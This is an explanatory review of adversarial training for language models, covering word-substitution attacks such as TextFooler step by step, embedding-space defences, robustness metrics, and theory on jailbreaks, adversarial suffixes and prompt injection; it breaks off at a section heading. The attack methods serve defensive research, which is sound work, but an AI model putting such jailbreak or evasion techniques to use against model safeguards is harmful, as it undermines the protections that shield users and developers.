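# How much adversarial training improves the robustness of language models

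## How adversarial training works on text and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Researchers alter inputs until the model gets them wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. They then train the model to answer these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, correctly. The method began with image classifiers, and researchers have also used it on text models since 2016.

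Most experiments on text concern classifiers, which read a passage and choose a label for it, such as positive or negative for a film review. In papers from 2019 to 2024, the classifier is usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its relatives, which the researchers train further on labelled examples of the task. Chat models are vulnerable to a related attack, the jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

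For example, a classifier might label the review "A warm and touching portrait of an old fisherman" as positive. If someone changes "touching" to "poignant", the label might flip to negative, even though the change wouldn't matter to a reader.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sets two conditions for a valid adversarial example. Let $x$ be the original text, $y$ its correct label, $x'$ the altered text and $f$ the classifier. Then $x'$ is valid if $f(x') \neq y$ and $Sim(x, x') \geq 0.84$. To compute the similarity score $Sim$, a second neural network turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The threshold replaces human judgement of whether the meaning survived, and it sometimes lets through changes that a reader would object to.

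### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the average error on the training data is small. It does not explicitly train the model to withstand altered inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy trained image models to do so. Others had already trained on mixtures of clean and adversarial images, but each adversarial image took a lot of computation to make. The paper's fast gradient sign method needs much less. It computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the model's error, then changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. Adversarial training cut one kind of network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

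Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal in a form that most later work on text has taken over. It starts from the worst-case loss $W$ on a single input:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Training then minimises the average of $W$ over the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; W(\theta, x, y)$$

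Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $(x,y)$ is an input with its correct label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The loss $L$ is higher when the model's answer is worse. The alteration is $\delta$, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations the attacker may make, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The inner maximisation is an attack, which finds the allowed alteration that raises the loss most for each input. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

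If the worst-case loss is small for an input, no alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model on that input. This guarantee covers only alterations in $\mathcal{S}$, and it requires an exact or nearly exact solution to the inner problem.

For images, attacks probably come close to finding the worst allowed input. A pixel can change by any small amount, so a small step along the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) gives a slightly worse image that is still a valid input. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, takes such a step, moves the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different altered images, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that the attack finds nearly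 the worst images, though they acknowledge that a much worse one could still exist in some isolated spot. Training against the attack did not make their models fully robust. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

A text model receives each word as a long list of zeros with a single one in it. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that such a list cannot be changed by a tiny amount, so an attacker has to replace whole words. Yoo and Qi (2021) calculate in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text of $N$ words with $M$ possible replacements for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. A 20-word review with 50 candidates per word has about $10^{34}$. Even a search that skips nearly all of them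 can need tens of thousands of runs of the model to produce one adversarial example, and training needs thousands of examples.

The set of allowed changes is also harder to define for text than for images. Shifting every pixel in a photograph slightly doesn't change what it shows, but two words with similar embeddings (the vectors of numbers a model uses to represent them) can have opposite meanings. In the film-review model that Miyato and colleagues used as their baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good".

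### A greedy attack, step by step

Attackers therefore settle for a greedy search, which improves the attack one word at a time and never revisits earlier changes. The best-known version is TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's prediction changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, and later papers use it as a standard test. It works from the scores that the model gives each label, without access to the model's weights.

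1. Rank the words. Delete each word in turn, run the model, and record how far the score of the correct label falls. If the deletion alone flips the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Leave out words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the most important word and collect up to 50 synonyms from a table of embeddings built for finding synonyms. Discard any whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.7.
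3. Discard candidates with a different part of speech. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and discard those that push the sentence similarity below a set threshold.
4. Run the model on each sentence that is left. If any of them flips the label, stop, and keep the one closest in meaning to the original.
5. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's score the most, move to the next word in the ranking and repeat from step 2. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

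In the fisherman review, suppose deleting "touching" lowers the positive score more than deleting any other word. The candidate replacements might be "poignant", "affecting" and "handling". The part-of-speech check removes "handling". If "poignant" flips the label, the attack ends after one substitution. If neither remaining candidate flips it, the attack keeps the one that lowers the score more and then tries replacing "warm".

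TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about one word in six and ran the model 166 times per review on average. Much of the drop depended on the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

These altered sentences are adversarial examples in the full sense only if they keep their meaning for a human reader. Jin and colleagues had people label a mix of original and altered sentences, using 100 adversarial examples from each of two tasks. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases on film reviews and in 85% on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. People also disagree about unaltered sentences, so the attack doesn't cause all of the mismatches, but it clearly causes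 some. In one altered sentence a man "testify the ransom money" to another, where the original had "shows". In SNLI, swapping "kid" for "girl" can change the correct answer, in which case a model is right to change its label.

### Four ways to train

In the simplest method, adversarial data augmentation, researchers attack a trained model once, add the resulting adversarial examples to the training data with their original labels, and train again. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, call it the most common approach for text. Jin and colleagues tried it in a preliminary experiment, and BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The method falls short of the min-max objective because the examples are near the worst case for the old weights, and the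 retrained model has different weights with different weak points.

Input-space training tries to close that gap by renewing the examples as the model changes. In Yoo and Qi's version, called A2T, the model first trains on the clean data for one pass. Before each of three further passes, an attack runs against the current model until it has produced adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set. The model then trains on clean and adversarial text together, with equal weight on both losses. To save time, A2T replaces the slow parts of the TextFooler attack. It ranks all the words using a single gradient computation, whereas TextFooler runs the model once for each word it deletes, and it checks sentence similarity with a smaller network. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Using more adversarial examples did not reliably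 make the model more robust. In a test on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the 20% setting did better than larger shares.

Embedding-space training alters a sentence's embeddings directly instead of searching through words. Miyato and colleagues, who introduced this form of adversarial training for text, shifted the embeddings by a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss. A model could make the shift negligible by learning very large embeddings, so they rescaled the embeddings to prevent this. The shifted vectors do not correspond to real words, so an attacker who can only enter text cannot produce them. Miyato and colleagues stated that they did not intend the method as a defence.

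The adversarial training was meant to improve clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. On IMDB, it reduced the test error from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random shifts on the same labelled data reduced it only to 7.20%, so the choice of direction mattered. In the embeddings, "bad" dropped from third to nineteenth among the neighbours of "good", presumably because a small shift from one word towards the other would reverse the label if the two stayed close together.

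Adversarial training can lower a model's accuracy on clean images. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites losses of as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on the larger ImageNet collection. On text, it can instead improve accuracy on clean data, and this difference set the direction of the early work. *FreeLB* studied performance on ordinary text rather than security. Its method raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

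FreeLB has since become a standard method of embedding-space training, including in work on defence. It builds on projected gradient steps. If $X$ is the sentence as a table of embeddings and $\delta_t$ the shift after $t$ steps, the next shift is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

where $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the result back whenever its total length exceeds $\epsilon$. Plain adversarial training takes $K$ such steps and updates the weights only at the last point. FreeLB makes use of the earlier points as well. The computation that yields the gradient for the shift also yields the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost, so FreeLB averages the $K$ weight gradients and makes one update with the average. The effect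 is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, with each sentence present at several stages of the climb towards higher loss.

Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who changes embeddings as strictly stronger than one who changes text, because the embedding attacker can make changes that no word substitution could. This holds only if the ball of radius $\epsilon$ is large enough to contain the real substitutes, and often it isn't. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that a ball fits a word's synonyms badly. A small ball leaves some of them out, and a large one includes a lot of space where no synonym lies. An axis-aligned box can cover every synonym, but the extra space inside it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

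Their alternative, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), trains within the region that the synonyms themselves span. Any point in that region is a blend of synonym embeddings:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_j w_j\, v(s_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

where $v(s_j)$ is the embedding of the $j$-th synonym (the list includes the word itself) and $w_j$ its share in the blend. This is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the synonyms. The inner maximisation now amounts to finding the worst shares. Gradient steps can do that without ever leaving the region. A blend of half "touching" and half "poignant" is still not a word, so ASCC adds a penalty that pushes the shares towards a single synonym. The penalty seems to matter: in one comparison, accuracy under PWWS, another greedy word-substitution attack, was 61.6% without it and 75.7% at a moderate setting.

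*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces DNE, which uses the same kind of region but starts from random blends. It draws the shares of each blend from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative numbers that sum to one, and then moves them by gradient steps towards higher loss. During training the region also includes synonyms of synonyms, because a model under attack receives the attacker's word, and its neighbourhood at test time surrounds that word instead of the original. DNE also blends at random when it classifies and averages the predictions over several blends, so a gain over a plain classifier can come from the averaging as well as the training. Both DNE and ASCC need a list of synonyms in advance, and an attacker may use a different list.

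### What the measures count

Li and colleagues report four numbers for each defence. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that it still gets right after an attack has tried to change the answer. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. The fourth number is the average number of times the attack has to run the model.

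Take their figures for BERT without any defence on AG News, a collection of news items sorted into four topics. Clean accuracy is 94.5% and accuracy under TextFooler is 19.1%. If both came from the same inputs, the success rate would be

$$\frac{94.5 - 19.1}{94.5} \approx 79.8\%$$

Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79.6%. Their figure differs slightly because they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attack on 1,000 inputs drawn from it at random. Working backwards, BERT must have classified about 936 of those 1,000 correctly before the attack. TextFooler then made BERT misclassify about 745 of the 936, or 79.6%, leaving 191 correct.

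Accuracy under attack can overestimate robustness because a greedy search may miss adversarial examples that exist. Accuracy against the worst allowed alteration is therefore either equal or lower. Accuracy under attack can also underestimate robustness when an alteration changes a sentence's correct label, because the model may be marked wrong for classifying the new sentence correctly.

Accuracy under attack also depends on the limits set on the attacker. Li and colleagues let the attacker change at most 30% of the words in a news item and capped queries to the model at 50 per word of text. BERT's accuracy on AG News under this attack was 19.1%. Jin and colleagues, who did not cap the share of words changed, had reported 12.5% for the same model, dataset and attack. The two papers also used different trained copies of BERT and different test samples, so the limits may not explain the whole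 gap. Because of such differences, accuracy under attack from one paper is a poor baseline for judging a defence in another.

### Three things called robustness

Calling a model "more robust" after adversarial training can mean that it resists the attack used in training, that it resists attacks whose examples were not in the training data, or that it does well on ordinary text from a new source. Yoo and Qi measured all three for BERT, trained separately on IMDB and on the shorter reviews in MR. They used Yelp's business reviews as the new source.

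| Measure | IMDB: ordinary training | IMDB: A2T | MR: ordinary training | MR: A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of A2T, the trained attack | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| Success rate of TextFooler, an unseen attack | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy on Yelp reviews | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.60% | 88.45% |

On IMDB, all three measures improve, but by very different amounts. On MR, adversarial training reduces the success rate of the attack used in training by more than a third but barely changes TextFooler's, and accuracy on Yelp falls by two points. The top row alone is therefore misleading about the MR model.

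Unseen attacks also differ in how closely they resemble the attack used in training. TextFooler is similar to A2T, the training attack, because both draw synonyms from the same kind of embedding table and apply the same part-of-speech check. PWWS is less similar because it takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. After training with A2T, PWWS's success rate on IMDB fell from 87.5% to 70.9%, so the benefit there extended beyond one source of synonyms. For the model trained on Yelp reviews, however, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%.

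Measured robustness also depends on whether the attack is run against the new model or its old examples are reused. Yoo and Qi collected altered reviews that had fooled the ordinarily trained BERT and tested the A2T-trained one on them. On IMDB, it classified 93.96% of the TextFooler examples correctly. But when TextFooler was run again, this time against the A2T-trained model, 66.0% of its attempts succeeded.

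## Theoretical reasons to expect limited gains

Yoo and Qi's retrained IMDB model resisted most old adversarial examples, but a new attack still found many that worked. One would expect this if training covers only a small part of what an attacker can write. There are several theoretical arguments for why adversarial training on text should be limited in this way. Most of them identify a real obstacle, but none proves that the gains must be small.

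### The number of possible texts

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, count the possible texts much as Yoo and Qi do: a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ substitutes each has $(n+1)^m$ versions, including the original. With four substitutes per word, a 20-word sentence has $5^{20}$ versions, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions, with at most eight substitutes per word. Data augmentation adds only a handful of these to the training set.

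The count alone does not prove that gains are limited, because a model can classify a text correctly without having seen it in training. For example, a classifier might give each word a score and add the scores. The 20-word sentence involves only 100 word scores. If the lowest scores at each position still add up to more than the threshold for the correct label, the classifier labels all $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ versions correctly.

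Neural networks don't simply add up word scores, so whether they generalise this well is an empirical question. Jia and colleagues tested part of this question on small networks that predate BERT. They added four randomly altered copies of each training text, then attacked the trained models with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly changes and recombines them. Accuracy under attack rose from 40.3% to 70.8% on SNLI, but only from 7.9% to 35.2% on IMDB, where it was still not high with up to 64 copies per text. The same network designs reached 73.7% on SNLI and 75.0% on IMDB with certified training, which minimises a computed upper limit on the loss over all allowed versions of a text. The IMDB network could therefore become much more robust than it did from training on random copies.

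Text length probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks. The SNLI attacker could change only one of the two sentences, whereas IMDB reviews average about 200 words. In the additive classifier, suppose each swap is equally likely to move the total score up or down by $s$. Then $m$ random swaps mostly cancel out and typically move the score by $s\sqrt{m}$, while an attacker who picks every swap moves it by $sm$. With 20 swapped words, the random effect is about $4.5s$ and the attacker's is $20s$. With 200, they are about $14s$ and $200s$. Randomly altered copies of a long review are therefore far milder than an attack on it. Jia and colleagues also found that augmentation did not prevent the errors that took many changed words to produce, which fits this explanation.

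This is a stronger objection to random augmentation than to adversarial training, which needs only the worst version of each sentence. Adversarial training depends instead on how close the search gets to that version, and a greedy search that tries each of the 80 possible substitutions once can easily miss a damaging combination. Jia and colleagues did not test adversarial training because a search at every training step would have been too slow, so their experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked.

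### Embeddings that match no word

Embedding-space training avoids searching through combinations of word substitutions, since one gradient step can move every word's embedding at once. But it trains on a ball around each embedding, which fits the word's synonyms badly, as Dong and colleagues argued. A small ball may contain no other word's embedding.

The problem is clearest when each token (a word or word piece) is represented as a list of zeros with a single one, the form in which text models take input. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that replacing one token with another moves such a vector by $\sqrt{2}$. A ball of smaller radius around a token's vector contains no other token, while a ball of radius $\sqrt{2}$ contains the entire vocabulary, including antonyms. Learned embeddings reduce the problem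 by placing some words closer together than others, but the nearest words are not always the closest in meaning.

The settings of the training attack also limit how far it can look. In the FreeLB update, the gradient is divided by its own length, so every step adds a vector of length $\alpha$ to the shift $\delta_t$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\|\delta_{t+1}\| \le \|\delta_t\| + \alpha$$

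The projection back into the ball of radius $\epsilon$ can only shorten the shift. Starting from zero, $t$ steps therefore reach at most

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \min(\epsilon,\; t\alpha)$$

Li and colleagues derive the $t\alpha$ part of this bound, which implies that raising the radius above $t\alpha$ has no effect. For example, three steps of size 0.1 can move an embedding at most 0.3, so a radius of 1 does not constrain it. Searching a wider region requires more steps or larger ones, and Li and colleagues found that this improved robustness up to a point.

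The limit $t\alpha$ applies to the shift of the whole sentence, so one embedding can move that far only if all the others stay fixed. If the shift is spread evenly across a 44-word news item, each embedding moves at most $t\alpha/\sqrt{44}$, or about 15% of the total. An attacker who replaces $k$ words, each with a synonym at distance $r$, shifts the sentence by $r\sqrt{k}$, which is about $3.6r$ for 13 words. A radius of $r$ is therefore too small to cover this attack. A radius of $3.6r$ is large enough, but it also lets a single embedding move 3.6 times the distance to its synonym, where it may be closer to unrelated words.

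Adversarial training may still improve robustness outside the ball. Training at one point also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, and if the model's output changes slowly near a word, it may also change slowly further out. But low loss inside the ball does not guarantee low loss on real substitutions outside it, so how much robustness carries over has to be measured.

### Substitutions that change the right answer

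Input-space training uses real words, but human checks by Jin and colleagues showed that some of the substitutes are not synonyms in context. When a swap such as "girl" for "kid" changes the correct answer, keeping the old label trains the model to give a wrong answer.

An attack is likely to change a text's meaning more often than random word substitution would, because it searches for swaps that change the model's prediction, and a good model's prediction should change when the meaning does. As a model becomes more robust to harmless swaps, a growing share of the attacks that still succeed may be cases where the model's new prediction is correct.

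Jia and colleagues encountered the problem when they considered giving all neighbouring words the same embedding as a shortcut. They took each word's neighbours from a vector space built to keep antonyms apart, but linking neighbours of neighbours still put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". No single swap turns "good" into "bad", but a chain of swaps does. To tell praise from complaint, a model must treat at least two neighbours in that chain differently, so it cannot ignore every swap.

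Label noise could explain why input-space training sometimes lowers clean accuracy. In Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, A2T lowered BERT's accuracy from 93.49% to 92.59% on IMDB and from 85.27% to 83.58% on MR. They attribute the drop to altered texts whose original labels no longer fit, which they say encourage overfitting. Back-translation, which takes the whole sentence into account by translating a text into another language and back, left accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.44% on IMDB and 84.96% on MR. However, back-translation also doesn't try to fool the model, so A2T's larger drop could come from its search for texts the model gets wrong rather than from label noise.

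Jia and colleagues' certified training caused a larger drop in clean accuracy, from 89% to 81% on IMDB. The model got only 86% of its own training reviews right, so overfitting was not the cause. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. They suggest that the large set of alterations may add noise, but a big enough network should be able to memorise noisy data. So wrong labels are a problem, but it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy they explain.

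### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The training objective might also limit the gains. Altinisik and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter regression that predicts $y$ as $\theta x$. Ordinary least squares minimises $(\theta x - y)^2$. A smoothness penalty adds $(\theta(x+\delta) - \theta x)^2$, the squared change in the prediction when the input shifts by $\delta$. The adversarial loss instead adds $(\theta(x+\delta) - y)^2$, the squared error on the shifted input.

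For one data point with $x=1$ and $y=0.5$, least squares gives $\theta = 0.5$, which fits the point exactly. With $\delta = 0.5$, the smoothness penalty gives

$$\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2+\delta^2} = \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.4$$

and the adversarial loss gives

$$\theta = \frac{2xy + y\delta}{x^2+(x+\delta)^2} = \frac{1.25}{3.25} \approx 0.385$$

If the shift is $-0.5$, the adversarial formula gives $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$. The smoothness result stays at 0.4 because it depends on $\delta$ only through $\delta^2$. The table lists each prediction's distance from 0.5 at the original input and at both shifted inputs.

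| Training | $\theta$ | Error at $x=1$ | Error at $x=1.5$ | Error at $x=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, shift of +0.5 | 0.385 | 0.115 | 0.077 | 0.308 |
| Adversarial, shift of −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each adversarial fit does better than least squares against the shift used in training and worse against the opposite one, and both lose accuracy at the original input. Least squares has the smallest worst-case error of the four, at 0.25, so the adversarial fits lose accuracy without gaining worst-case robustness. The loss of accuracy comes from fixing the shift in advance, as Altinisik and colleagues do to get their formulas. Under the min-max objective, the adversary may choose the sign after seeing $\theta$, and the best $\theta$ is again 0.5, with no loss of accuracy. The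 example is therefore closer to data augmentation with a fixed set of examples than to full adversarial training.

The general belief in a trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from work outside language. Altinisik and colleagues cite *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) for it, and Li and colleagues cite *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Neither of the cited papers proved its result for text.

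If every allowed substitution preserves the correct answer, a classifier that is always correct is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so any trade-off between the two must come from limits of the model or its training. Experiments on text have found mixed effects on clean accuracy. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests, A2T lowered it, but embedding-space training with projected gradient steps raised it to 93.80% on IMDB and 86.59% on MR. That training shifted embeddings by at most 0.003, so the gain may have little to do with resisting attacks.

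### Proofs about language models

A classifier's attacker has to preserve the meaning of a given text. Someone attacking a chat model can write any prompt at all, which makes guarantees harder to come by. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove an impossibility-style result for this case. They treat the model's distribution over texts, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

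$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

The weight $w$ measures how common the bad part is before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the bad part's average score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number. The quantity $\beta$ measures how easily the two parts can be told apart. It is a lower limit on the average evidence that each new sentence drawn from $P_-$ gives for $P_-$ as its source, measured as the logarithm of a probability ratio.

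The attacker builds a prompt from sentences that $P_-$ would produce. A model that predicts text has to work out what kind of text it is continuing, and each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of $P_-$ by a factor of roughly $e^\beta$ or more. After about $\ln(1/w)/\beta$ sentences, the odds are even, and further sentences tip them towards $P_-$. The theorem says that some prompt of length

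$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta} + \ln 4\right)$$

brings the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \eta$, for any margin $\eta > 0$.

Wolf and colleagues suggest, based on experiments on Llama models, that $\ln(1/w)$ might be between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. If the values are 20 and 10, the bad part has a weight of about two in a billion. With a margin of 0.1, the formula then gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If further training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the required length would grow by only $\ln(1000)/10$, or 0.7 of a sentence. The theorem covers any training that leaves $w$ above zero, including adversarial training, as long as the theorem's assumptions still hold afterwards.

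Training can also change $\beta$. Wolf and colleagues estimated that it was five times as large in a chat model trained on human feedback as in the same model before that training. They conjecture that such training generally makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. $P_-$ has to stay bad after every possible prompt, the two parts have to remain distinguishable, and $w$ has to stay the same however long the text grows. These conditions don't follow from the fact that a language model gives every text some positive probability. If adversarial training taught a model to return to refusing after a harmful beginning, for instance, the first condition might fail and the theorem would no longer apply.

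Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it by training a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on disagreeable statements. They sampled prompts from this copy and gave them to the original chat model, whose behaviour turned negative within a few sentences, close to the three their estimates implied. This supports the mechanism, though getting a model to make disagreeable statements is a milder test than getting it to give dangerous instructions.

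More recent impossibility results also point to limits on robustness. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. It argues that training can improve average behaviour but cannot guarantee worst-case robustness when instructions and data share one embedding space. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns defences wrapped around a model rather than training. It proves that no continuous wrapper can remove all failures while preserving the model's usefulness.

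Fu and colleagues report a more encouraging result for jailbreaks that append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more computation to produce during training. In their theory, resisting suffixes of length $M$ requires training only on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$.

The proof concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt is a list of $N$ solved examples of a linear regression, followed by a question, and the attacker appends further examples with inputs shifted by a bounded amount. After training with $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, the model's average worst-case error against $M_{\text{test}}$ of them is at most

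$$C\left(d + \frac{d^2}{N} + \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\,N^2\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $C$ is a constant. Training with 10 altered examples and testing with 100 makes the last fraction equal to 1. If the attacker uses 400, training with 20 brings it back to 1. The factor $N^2$ remains, however, so matching the lengths in this way stops the bound from growing but doesn't make it small. The result also assumes normally distributed data, suffixes that are not too long compared with the prompt, and training on a simpler upper limit of the adversarial loss.

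Fu and colleagues tested the prediction that attack success rises with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the test and training suffix lengths. They trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for suffixes. Training suffixes had 5 to 50 tokens and test suffixes had 5 to 120. For GCG, the correlation was above 0.7 on every model. Results were mixed for suffix attacks not used in training. For GCQ, for example, the correlation was about 0.7 on some models and zero on Llama 3 8B. Against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate on Vicuna 7B from 84% to 42%. Training with 50-token suffixes brought no further gain, with a success rate of 55%.

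The two theories are compatible because Wolf and colleagues prove that a bad prompt exists among all possible texts, while Fu and colleagues put an upper bound on the average error against one restricted kind of attack. A model could become much harder to break with adversarial suffixes and still fail on a few well-chosen sentences.

A follow-up, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), examines why embedding-space training helps against jailbreaks made of real tokens. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix to the same kind of linear transformer and prove an error bound that falls as the training radius grows. The bound also depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. Very large and very small singular values both weaken the bound, so Fu and Wang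 add a penalty that evens them out. On six language models, they report a better balance between jailbreak resistance and usefulness than with standard embedding-space training.

This is a reason to expect some benefit from training on vectors that match no word, but it only partly answers the mismatch argument. Fu and Wang's model has continuous inputs and a linear embedding, so a bounded change to the input always produces a bounded change to the embedding, which a large enough ball will cover. Real vocabularies have gaps between words, which the proof does not account for.

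## Controlled comparisons of defences on text classifiers

The theoretical arguments don't establish how much adversarial training helps, and results from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different attacks and limits. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT against the same attacks. Later comparisons contradict some of their results, mainly on whether embedding-space training helps much.

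### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Li and colleagues trained BERT with each defence on AG News and IMDB, then attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. TextBugger mixes synonyms with misspellings. In BERT-Attack, a second BERT model proposes replacements that fit the surrounding words.

All three attacks followed the similarity and query limits described earlier and chose from at most 50 candidates per word. They could change 30% of the words in a news item (about 13 words on average) or 10% of the words in an IMDB review (about 21). Without such a cap, some attacks change every word in a sentence, which Li and colleagues thought too difficult for any defence to resist. The cap therefore makes the test easier for the defences than the attacks' original settings.

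The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean text and under two of the attacks. PGD trains the model on embeddings perturbed by plain projected gradient steps. SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results.

| Defence | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
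| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
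| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

Each figure for accuracy under attack comes from 1,000 test texts, so small differences mean little. A figure near 30% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/1000}$, or 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about three points either way. FreeLB and SAFER are therefore tied under TextFooler on AG News, but FreeLB++'s lead there is far too large to be due to chance.

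Data augmentation comes second in the same column, at 38.6%, but it had the advantage of training on examples from a known attack, which it requires. PGD and FreeLB train without any altered words. On IMDB, augmentation does worse than both, and its gain against BERT-Attack, from 5.8% to 7.4%, could be due to chance. This fits the counting argument, since a few added examples cover a much smaller share of the possible attacks on a 200-word review than on a 44-word news item.

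FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues proposed themselves, has the highest accuracy under TextFooler on both datasets and loses no clean accuracy, but 46.0% of TextFooler's attacks on it still succeeded on AG News. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK (49.5% accuracy) and, by a small margin, ordinary FreeLB both do better than FreeLB++.

### Why FreeLB++ did better

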